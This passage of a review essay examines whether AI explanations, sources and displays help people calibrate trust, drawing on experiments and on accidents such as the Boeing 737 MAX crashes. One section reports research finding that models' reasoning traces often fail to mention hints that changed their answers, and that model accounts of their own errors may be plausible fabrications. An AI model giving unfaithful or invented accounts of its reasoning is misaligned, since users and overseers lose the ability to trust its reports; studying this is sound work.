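That experiment measured reliance over whole sets of missions, so it can't show how trust changed after any one error. The other display experiments described here don't report this either. Researchers could test it directly by giving everyone the same errors, varying whether the display had revealed the conditions for them, and collecting trust ratings immediately before and after each one. Yang and colleagues collected ratings after every trial in their memory experiment, so the method exists. Until someone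 uses it to test these displays, the claim that they reduce the effect of an error on trust is a reasonable prediction with only indirect support.

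## Systems that explain every answer

Unlike most of the displays in the military experiments, current AI models give reasons without being specially designed to. When asked a factual question, they usually give supporting details along with the answer. Older decision aids need a separate method to produce reasons, such as a program that highlights the part of an X-ray image that most influenced the result. In both cases, the user sees the reason before she knows whether the answer is wrong, and she may never find out. The reason can therefore affect whether she notices an error and how much trust she loses if she does.

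### Evidence or persuasion

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Some received the wrong answer, "yes", with an explanation that put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Readers who compare the two figures can see that Brazil has only about half the population and reject the answer, but those who don't may trust it more because the explanation is fluent and full of precise figures.

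An explanation helps a reader judge whether an answer is right only if explanations of wrong answers look different to her from explanations of right ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a reader spots a flaw in half of its explanations for wrong answers but in only a tenth of those for right answers. The chance that an answer is right is then 44% if she spots a flaw and 88% if she doesn't. If the explanations for wrong answers are written so smoothly that she spots a flaw in only a tenth of those too, the chance stays at 80% whether or not she spots one, so a convincing explanation gives her no reason to be more confident.

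Language models probably write convincing explanations even for wrong answers. Developers often train them on people's preferences, and Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer longer and more detailed responses. They also cite experiments in which people found explanations compelling even when these contained very little. Readers who lack time or knowledge tend to judge an explanation by its fluency, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

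A persuasive explanation can still reduce errors if the model is right more often than its user. But it may also lead the user to rely more on a bad system, as with the students who heard why a contrast detector might err.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight difficult questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was right on half of them. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The last column of the table averages accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

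| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| **Explanation** | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| **Sources** | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| **Explanation and sources** | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers report no significant difference. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help, so people who saw only the answer agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones.

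Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. This gap may be partly because careful people are more likely to click. The study's links were real and mostly accurate, but links to irrelevant or invented pages might make wrong answers look more credible.

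Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, including the one about Brazil, contradicted themselves in ways that showed the answer was wrong. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it didn't. A language model wrote the explanations and the contradictions arose by chance, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

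Explanations also discouraged people from looking further. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of participants who saw only the answer wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% of those who saw an explanation. In ordinary use, a follow-up question might have helped them find the mistake.

The best choice of display depends on how often the model is right. If these agreement rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people would answer 72% of questions correctly with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both, compared with 63% with only the answer. Sources alone would lead to more correct answers than explanations alone only if the model was right less than about 75% of the time. But people who always copied the 90% model would be right 90% of the time, so underreliance would still be the bigger problem.

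*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, but if the model's answers were mostly right, the explanations could have done this just by persuading volunteers to accept them.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

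Many current models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reading this trace helps people judge the answer. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

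Each participant judged whether a model's answers to eight problems were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups, also of 25, saw the answers with either the full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

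| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| **Full reasoning trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| **Summary of the trace** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| **Argument for** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. People who read the full trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones. Those who read the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as did those who read both sides, though the improvement was smaller.

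The argument for the answer fits their description better, since it led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, though the increase was larger for right answers. The researchers also measured false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation and lowest, at 41%, among those who saw both sides.

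Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment is some evidence that arguments against an answer help people reject errors, but a larger one would have to confirm it.

Two-sided explanations may also work less well than full traces when a model is usually right. In this study, where half the answers were wrong, both led to exactly the same number of correct judgements. If people's rates of accepting right and wrong answers stayed the same for a model that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 72% of its answers correctly with full traces and 66% with two-sided explanations, because the arguments against each answer would lead them to reject more correct ones.

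### Explanations of images

In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed people's behaviour before, during and after a run of errors. Their 280 participants screened X-ray images of 39 bags for weapons and tools with help from an AI detector. The detector was right on the first 12 bags, wrong on the next three and right on the last 24. Participants had to notice the errors themselves, although they could open a bag to check what was in it, which took ten seconds.

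Some participants saw a saliency map, which highlights the part of the image that most influenced the detector. Others saw two similar objects from the detector's training images. A comparison group saw no explanation. All three errors were false alarms for some participants, meaning the detector reported a forbidden object that wasn't there, and misses for others.

When the detector was wrong, people shown saliency maps agreed with it less often than people shown similar images, and they made more accurate decisions. The difference probably comes from what the pictures show. If the detector mistakes a harmless object for a knife, a saliency map highlights that object, so the screener can look at it again. The similar images came only from the category the detector had chosen, so the screener would see two real knives, which make the mistake look more reasonable. Wang and colleagues note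 that earlier experiments, in which similar images helped people more, used examples from several categories.

Participants who saw either kind of explanation for every bag did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or trust ratings from those who saw no explanations. The errors were on easy bags, and in a pilot study people without help were right 91% of the time, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. They might matter more on bags that people find hard.

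When the detector missed something, it showed no picture, only a sentence saying it had found nothing suspicious. Participants who could choose whether to see an explanation asked for one less often during the misses, and more often during the false alarms, than before these errors. The security officer whose program missed a knife would have had the same problem, because a saliency map can't highlight an object that the program never detected.

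People who had experienced misses went on to agree with the detector more than those who had experienced false alarms. They also rated it as less harmful, although a missed weapon is the more dangerous error. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pictures shown with false alarms made the detector's limits more obvious. If so, an explanation can make people lose more trust after an error. However, the kind of explanation varied with the kind of error, so people may simply dislike false alarms more.

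### More confidence without more accuracy

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. Participants solved a logic puzzle alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then its explanation, and could change their own answer at each stage. Accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer but levelled off when they saw the explanation, while confidence rose only with the explanation. The explanation might have affected their choices more if it had come before they first decided whether to follow the AI.

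Stated confidence can affect how often people accept an answer, even when the reasoning is unchanged. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked facts with a language model that showed its reasons. Some of the reasons ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", and others with an expression of doubt. Participants accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% after an expression of doubt. The researchers added these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so the sentences gave participants no information about its soundness.

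The same participants did respond to mistakes in the reasoning, accepting 94% of answers when the reasons were correct and 86% when the reasons contained an error. But readers who reject an answer because of an error in its reasons can end up rejecting a correct answer. In Sun and colleagues' example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasons places Miami in California.

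Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), examined how a feeling of understanding might lead people to accept bad advice. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI system's answer and made a final choice. The system was right half the time. For about half the participants, it also showed how much each feature of the car had contributed to its answer. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice slightly reduced their accuracy.

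People who felt that they understood the system better also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. People who held either attitude more strongly switched to wrong answers more often. Among people who held these attitudes about equally strongly, those who felt they understood the system better did so less often. Matschak and colleagues therefore argue that transparency helps people notice bad advice but also makes them trust the system and leave more of the decision to it.

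This is a plausible account of why explanations often disappoint, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they did not manipulate people's attitudes, only measured them at the end. Participants who had followed a lot of advice may have decided afterwards that the system was competent. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people.

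### Choosing when to explain

People may use an explanation differently if they make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people and an algorithm performed better together when people made their own decision first. Someone who has already reached an answer can compare it with the AI's reasons. But the paper describes the overall evidence on this order as unclear.

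Another approach divides a complex task into steps and asks the user to decide at each one whether to accept the AI's work. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that the success of this workflow depended heavily on how well people judged the intermediate steps. The workflow had no significant effect on users' reported trust in the system, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown any benefit.

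Designers can also let users decide when they want an explanation. In the baggage experiment, people who saw explanations only on request later rated the detector as more trustworthy and dependable than people who saw one for every bag, but their decisions were no more accurate. In the fact-checking experiment, trust and decisions did not differ significantly whether people saw the reasons at once, after a short delay or on request. Fatigue may explain the different results, since participants screened 39 bags under time pressure but checked only six facts.

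In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed the explanation according to how much the user trusted the system at that moment. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 problems each. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust from 0 to 10.

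High and low trust both predicted mistakes. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

When trust was low, supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI's calibration. When trust was high, opposing reasons reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. The sum of the two error rates also fell and decisions became more accurate, so the reasons did more than push people towards agreement or disagreement, which would have replaced one kind of error with the other. Giving supporting reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions worse.

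Participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw supporting reasons, so some of the benefit may have come from making them stop and think. In a separate test, Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. This suggests that the supporting reasons did more than add a delay, although the message came before the AI's answer and so gave people no extra time to consider that answer.

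The method would be hard to use outside a laboratory. Participants rated their trust after every problem, and the researchers couldn't infer it accurately enough from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, which most users of a language model don't. A company could also adopt only half of the method, giving reassuring reasons to doubtful users but no warnings to trusting ones.

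### Why the results differ

Much of the variation probably depends on how easily people can use an explanation to check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, proposes that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's recommendation. The population figures for Brazil allow this, as does a link to a reliable source. A saliency map allows it if the screener can recognise the highlighted object. The car buyer's chart of how each feature affected a price doesn't, because a person who can't estimate the price also can't tell whether the chart gives the right weight to the brand.

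The effect of an explanation also depends on what people already know. In the exam experiment, people who said they already knew the answer made correct judgements 80% of the time without an explanation and between 62% and 79% of the time with one. People who said they couldn't solve the problem were right 47% of the time without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, since someone who knows the answer has little to gain from an explanation and may abandon a correct view because of it.

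Feeling knowledgeable can have a different effect from being knowledgeable. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people played a game about cooperation while a program gave them advice. Some versions of the program made errors. On average, people who reported more familiarity with such games knew less about this one. They said they trusted the program more but followed its advice less. Explanations increased the use of advice only among the quarter of participants who reported the least familiarity, from about 30% to 40% of rounds.

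Among the quarter of participants who reported the most familiarity, explanations didn't change how often people followed the advice, but they made people less aware of what was happening in the game. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded these players. Even the worst version of the program played about as well as the average participant, so most people would have gained by following the better versions more often. Explanations that persuade only the least confident users leave much of this underreliance in place.

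Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. The correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with an explained AI recommendation than with no AI, but not significantly better than with the recommendation alone.

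In a larger meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. This average combines explanations that people can check with ones they can't, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from the better kinds. But it does show that adding an explanation doesn't reliably lead people to rely on AI appropriately.

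### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the system to its answer. A language model's explanation may instead be an argument for why the answer is correct. Similarly, a student who copies an answer from a neighbour and then writes a valid proof has given a good argument for the answer but not a faithful account of how she got it.

Many users don't make this distinction. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people as they used ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three people, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this. In the exam experiment, participants rated the arguments written after the answer as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it. They found 83% of these arguments helpful, compared with 57% of the reasoning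 traces. But a different model had written the arguments, so they could not have been a record of how the first model reached its answer.

A reasoning trace seems a better candidate, because the model writes it before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether traces reveal what influenced an answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful trace would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. DeepSeek R1 also wrote the traces in the exam experiment.

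These are older models, and hints are only one kind of influence, so the percentages may not apply to current systems or to ordinary questions. Still, they show that a trace can be coherent and relevant while leaving out something that changed the answer. Palod and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which whether a trace was correct was only loosely related to whether the answer was, and in which models reached correct answers after writing intermediate text with no clear meaning. Most users of leading commercial models see even less, because the companies show what appears to be a summary instead of the trace.

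Explanations of older kinds of AI have a similar weakness. The charts in the car-price experiment came from a method that estimates how each feature affected one prediction. Matschak and colleagues point out that such explanations approximate a complex model and can be incomplete, imprecise or misleading.

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer. A valid proof shows that a theorem is true however the model found the proof, and the figures for Brazil show that an answer is wrong whether or not the model used them. Faithfulness matters more when users want to predict the model's next mistake, because they need to know what caused the last one.

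People should place only limited trust in a language model's account of its own error, because the model may produce that account in the same way as any other plausible text, without access to a record of what went wrong. Suppose a nurse notices that a model has given the wrong dose for a drug and asks it why, and it replies that it confused the drug with another of a similar name. If the real cause was an outdated source and she checks only drugs with similar names, she may miss errors about many other drugs. By contrast, a robot that reports an open gripper can base its report on a sensor reading, which an engineer can inspect.

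Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests a way to test such an account. Someone could ask the same question about the drug under a name unlike any other drug's, then repeat the test for several drugs with and without similar names. If the errors occur only where names are similar, the model's explanation has some support. If they occur just as often elsewhere, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. Most users won't have time to run this test, so it falls mainly to developers and the organisations that deploy these systems.

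## Reports from workplaces and accidents

Most people in the experiments described so far had used the automation for a few hours at most, and its errors had little effect on them. Pilots, railway signallers and radiologists may work with one system for years, and in their jobs an error can kill someone. Studies of these workplaces can show whether operators stop relying on automation when errors have serious consequences, and how their trust changes with long use. The studies can rarely isolate the effect of an explanation, because operators who understand a system well have usually also had more training or practice with it.

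### Operators who switched automation off

Harvard researcher Shoshana Zuboff gave a classic account of underreliance at work in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, which describes the arrival of computers in several companies. Lee and See cite her for paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

Operators who had once checked the pulp in person now sat in front of a screen. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, quotes Zuboff on their "blunt mistrust of the electronic data" and their feeling that they could no longer see or touch their work. In *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's book, Woudhuysen writes that they weren't sure what the symbols on the screen meant or what pressing a button really did. Some used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked.

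In Zuboff's accounts, operators mistrusted the new system because they had lost direct contact with the pulp, not because of particular errors that nobody explained. They clearly didn't understand how the system worked, so a missing explanation is a plausible cause too, but her evidence doesn't establish it. The television cameras gave operators a way to check the data rather than a reason to believe it. Some workers also had a motive for mistrust that no explanation would have removed, because the computers recorded what they did. One worker feared that managers would start to "second-guess our minute-to-minute decisions".

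While some workers in the mills distrusted the computer, others learned to rely on it completely, according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 Christian Science Monitor article about the book.

The evidence from interviews with Gulf War soldiers who said they turned off their automated systems is thinner. Dzindolet and colleagues mention the interviews as a sign of underreliance, not as evidence of its cause. A soldier might switch off a system because it had made an error he couldn't explain, but also because it gave too many alarms, took too long to use or seemed worse than his own eyes.

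### Alarms that operators stop believing

Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they blame designers for often ignoring how rare the danger is when setting an alarm's sensitivity. Suppose a system warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. It catches 99% of real conflicts and gives a false warning for only 1% of safe pairs, but only one pair in 1,000 is really in conflict. Over 100,000 pairs, the system would give about 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones.

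| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Real conflict** | 99 | 1 |
| **No conflict** | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 9% of the warnings are genuine, although the system judges 99% of pairs correctly. A controller who responds slowly to these warnings has correctly learned that most are false. She may still be wrong to ignore them, since checking takes a few seconds and a collision could kill hundreds of people.

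An explanation could help the controller if it separated the warnings into kinds. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) distinguishes an unjustified warning from a nuisance warning, which is correct according to the system's settings but continues because the system hasn't registered the controller's response. Suppose 900 of the 999 false warnings concern pairs of aircraft that she has already instructed to turn, and none of the genuine warnings do. If she knows why these 900 occur, she can set them aside, and half of the rest will be genuine.

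In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 conflict alerts from American air traffic control centres, of which 45% were false. Controllers failed to respond to more alerts in centres with more false ones, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or answered them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They can see the traffic for themselves, so they can judge an alert independently, which an operator in a windowless control room may not be able to do.

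People sometimes disable an alarm instead of ignoring it. In 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the Federal Aviation Administration had restricted a low-altitude warning system there to get rid of nuisance alarms, so controllers received no warning to pass on. The agency ran the system itself, so its decision was probably not due to a lack of explanation for the alarms.

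Designers can also build systems that give fewer false alarms. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter jet and pulls it up when the jet is about to hit the ground. Its designers considered it more important to avoid interfering with the pilot than to prevent every crash, so it acts only at the last moment. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, is a case study of the test pilots who flew with it. In a related study published in 2016, Joseph Lyons and others found that false alarms, performance, transparency and familiarity with the manoeuvre all influenced test pilots' trust. All four affected the same few pilots, so the study can't show how much transparency mattered by itself.

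### Automation surprises

An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect and cannot explain. The system may be working as designed. For example, the same autopilot setting can mean different things in different modes. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One likely explanation is that the pilots meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that took the same digits as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as steep.

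Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757 in the late 1980s. More than half said the automation still surprised them after a year or more of flying the aircraft. According to Wiener, pilots commonly asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods found similar results in 1992 among pilots of a different Boeing model and collected detailed accounts of what had gone wrong.

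Sarter and Woods watched 20 airline pilots fly a simulator. Most of the pilots' difficulties came from losing track of which automation mode was active or from gaps in understanding how the modes worked together. These gaps showed mainly in unusual situations with little time to act, so a pilot could fly for months without discovering that she had misunderstood a mode.

This research establishes one part of the claim about unexplained errors, that missing information causes confusion, but it provides much less evidence about trust. The surveys measured whether the automation surprised pilots, not whether they relied on it less afterwards. Most kept using it, with good reason, since it was reliable and saved them work. A surprise could even mislead a pilot about the automation's reliability if she mistook a correct response to her own input for a fault.

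Professionals' trust ratings also may not predict what they will do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators perform several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators' trust scores did not predict how much they used the automation, though with so few participants the study could have missed a moderate effect. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high.

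### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most serious accidents involving automation that operators couldn't account for were two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had given this version of the 737 larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing did not describe the system in the pilots' manual or include it in their training.

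Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the first crash, Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2019. Engineers had fitted the aircraft with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The flight took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. The captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the aircraft was about to stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down.

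The captain used a switch on the control column to bring the nose back up. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times while the crew searched a handbook for the right procedure. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone aboard.

The missing information made it harder for the crew to control the aircraft, and the investigators listed it among nine contributing factors. They also blamed the dependence on one sensor, the faulty replacement and Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow an existing procedure. That procedure was to cut off power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. The night before, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cut-out switches and landed safely.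 They didn't know about MCAS either, so it was possible to land safely without knowing the cause. But their written report didn't mention the shaking column or the use of the switches, which would have been a useful warning to the next crew.

Information about a failure helps operators only if they can still correct it. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and repeated the procedure, but this partial explanation did not prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had the same kind of failure. The crew cut off electrical power to the stabiliser, but at high speed they couldn't move it by hand. They restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

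None of this tested the claim that unexplained errors reduce trust. The Lion Air pilots could neither trust nor distrust MCAS, because they didn't know it existed. The effect on trust came later, among people who learned what Boeing had not disclosed. In a recording of a November 2018 meeting with Boeing representatives, an American Airlines pilot complained about the company's lack of openness as well as the software, saying, "We flat out deserve to know what is on our airplanes."

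Passengers also lost trust. *The New York Times* reported in December 2019 that 40% of travellers in Boeing's own research were unwilling to fly on the aircraft. Two crashes that killed 346 people would have frightened passengers even if Boeing had been open, so it is unclear from this figure how much of the distrust came from the secrecy. In 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with American prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. A technical account of the failure could reassure people about the aircraft but not, by itself, about the company's honesty.

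American regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they detected a steep angle. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator. Any recovery of trust since then could therefore have come from the explanation, the redesign, the training or years of flights without a similar accident.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

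On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal near the island of Nantucket. It was about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt. The crew had trusted a system that had failed without their noticing.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose soon after departure, more than 33 hours before the grounding. Without a satellite signal, the receiver estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed, a method called dead reckoning. Wind and current gradually carried the ship away from this estimated position. The receiver had chirped for about a second when it lost the signal, and it displayed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (solution) in small letters, which the officers said they never saw.

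The autopilot steered by the receiver's position. It compared this position with its own dead reckoning and was designed to sound an alarm if the two differed too much. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, so the positions matched and no alarm sounded. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same receiver and didn't compare it with the ship's independent radio navigation system, which would have shown the error.

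On the final evening, the second officer failed to find a buoy marking the route along the shipping lanes, but told the captain that he had seen it. He later said that the GPS showed the ship on course and that the radar might have missed the buoy. He had explained away evidence that the navigation system was wrong. Trust can therefore affect which errors an operator recognises, in addition to being affected by the errors he does recognise.

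The Safety Board named the officers' overreliance on the automated system as a cause, along with poor training, procedures and design. A large, persistent message that the satellite signal was lost would probably have helped more than any later explanation, because the officers had to know there was an error before they could ask why.

Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* describes overreliance when people had less time to think. On the third day of the 2003 Iraq War, an almost entirely automated American Patriot battery mistook a British jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both men aboard. A week and a half later, a Patriot shot down an American jet and killed its pilot. The people supervising the system had deferred to its analysis. Crews evidently still relied on the Patriot to some extent after a known fatal error, although they have little chance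 to check when they believe a missile is seconds away.

### After years of use

Accidents are poor evidence of how operators usually behave, because investigators study operators only when something has gone wrong. Signallers on parts of the British railway have worked for decades with a system that sets routes for trains automatically. They can turn it off, block it from one section of track or set a route before it does. It doesn't show them which route it will choose.

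Researchers watched 21 experienced signallers at work for 90 minutes at a time and then asked them about the system. The signallers spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, but this ranged from 1% to 19%, even though those at the same workstation handled nearly the same trains. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted the system and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, but they rated its competence no differently from those who intervened most.

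This supports the idea that understanding matters more once a system is reliable enough for everyday work. But the researchers compared groups of about five to eight people on 19 statements for each of three activities, and found nine significant differences where chance alone would produce about three. Signallers could also have come to understand the system by leaving it to run and watching it. The study also did not record whether the interventions helped. The signallers agreed that the system did well in normal conditions, but most thought it did badly during disruption, so some of those who intervened often may have been right to do so.

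In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, Kahr and colleagues (2025) interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They readily pointed out its flaws but had still come to trust it. Inconsistency, including the developers' frequent attempts to improve the system, disrupted that trust. This fits the earlier evidence on predictable faults, since an operator who has learned where a system goes wrong may have to relearn this after an update. An unexplained update could therefore reduce trust even if it made the system more accurate.

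The experts also overrode decisions they knew to be correct in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, the system might give the same driver a third exhausting route in a row because that is the most efficient plan. A planner who changes it would count as underrelying on the system in most laboratory studies, but she is pursuing a goal that the system leaves out. A better explanation of the plan would not and should not change her mind.

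These interviews depend on memory, and they may have missed people who never came to trust the system and moved to other jobs. Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combines the interviews with four experiments, including one in which people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks. People became more tolerant of an AI system's errors as they got to know it, though not always appropriately. First experiences could also lead them to rely on it too much or too little for a time. The sharp drop in trust that laboratory studies usually find after an early error may therefore not predict how the same person will react a year later.

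*Missing Pieces* (2024), a trial with 51 gig drivers, tested a form of transparency during ordinary work. On seven days over two weeks, the drivers used a tool that recommended which hours to work, based on what drivers had earned in those hours before. The researchers varied how the tool presented the uncertainty in its estimates. Drivers trusted it more when it gave a range of likely earnings instead of one figure. Cautious wording and more detailed predictions made them more willing to rely on it even when their trust was low. The trial is better evidence about whether drivers will accept the tool's advice than about whether they know when to ignore it.

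Company records can cover many more decisions. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a study of about 575,000 observations from a retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Records like these can show which forecasts people change. To measure the effect of explanations, the retailer would also have to give them to only some planners.

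Long use may also weaken operators' skills. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that studies such as Kahr's examine whether people rely on AI appropriately over time, but not whether they keep the ability to reason without it. An operator who has lost that ability may understand why a system fails but still be unable to do better.

### Clinicians and software developers

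Radiologists often face a version of the unexplained error, in which a program disagrees with them and gives no reason. A 2022 study by Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina covered three departments of a large American hospital that used AI tools to look for breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age. The unexplained disagreements made radiologists in all three departments less certain. Radiologists in one department still regularly took the AI's results into account, because they had developed ways to test them against their own knowledge. Those in the other two effectively ignored the results.

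The lack of reasons didn't lead to rejection everywhere. But the departments used different tools for different tasks, so the radiologists who engaged with the AI may have had one that was easier to check.

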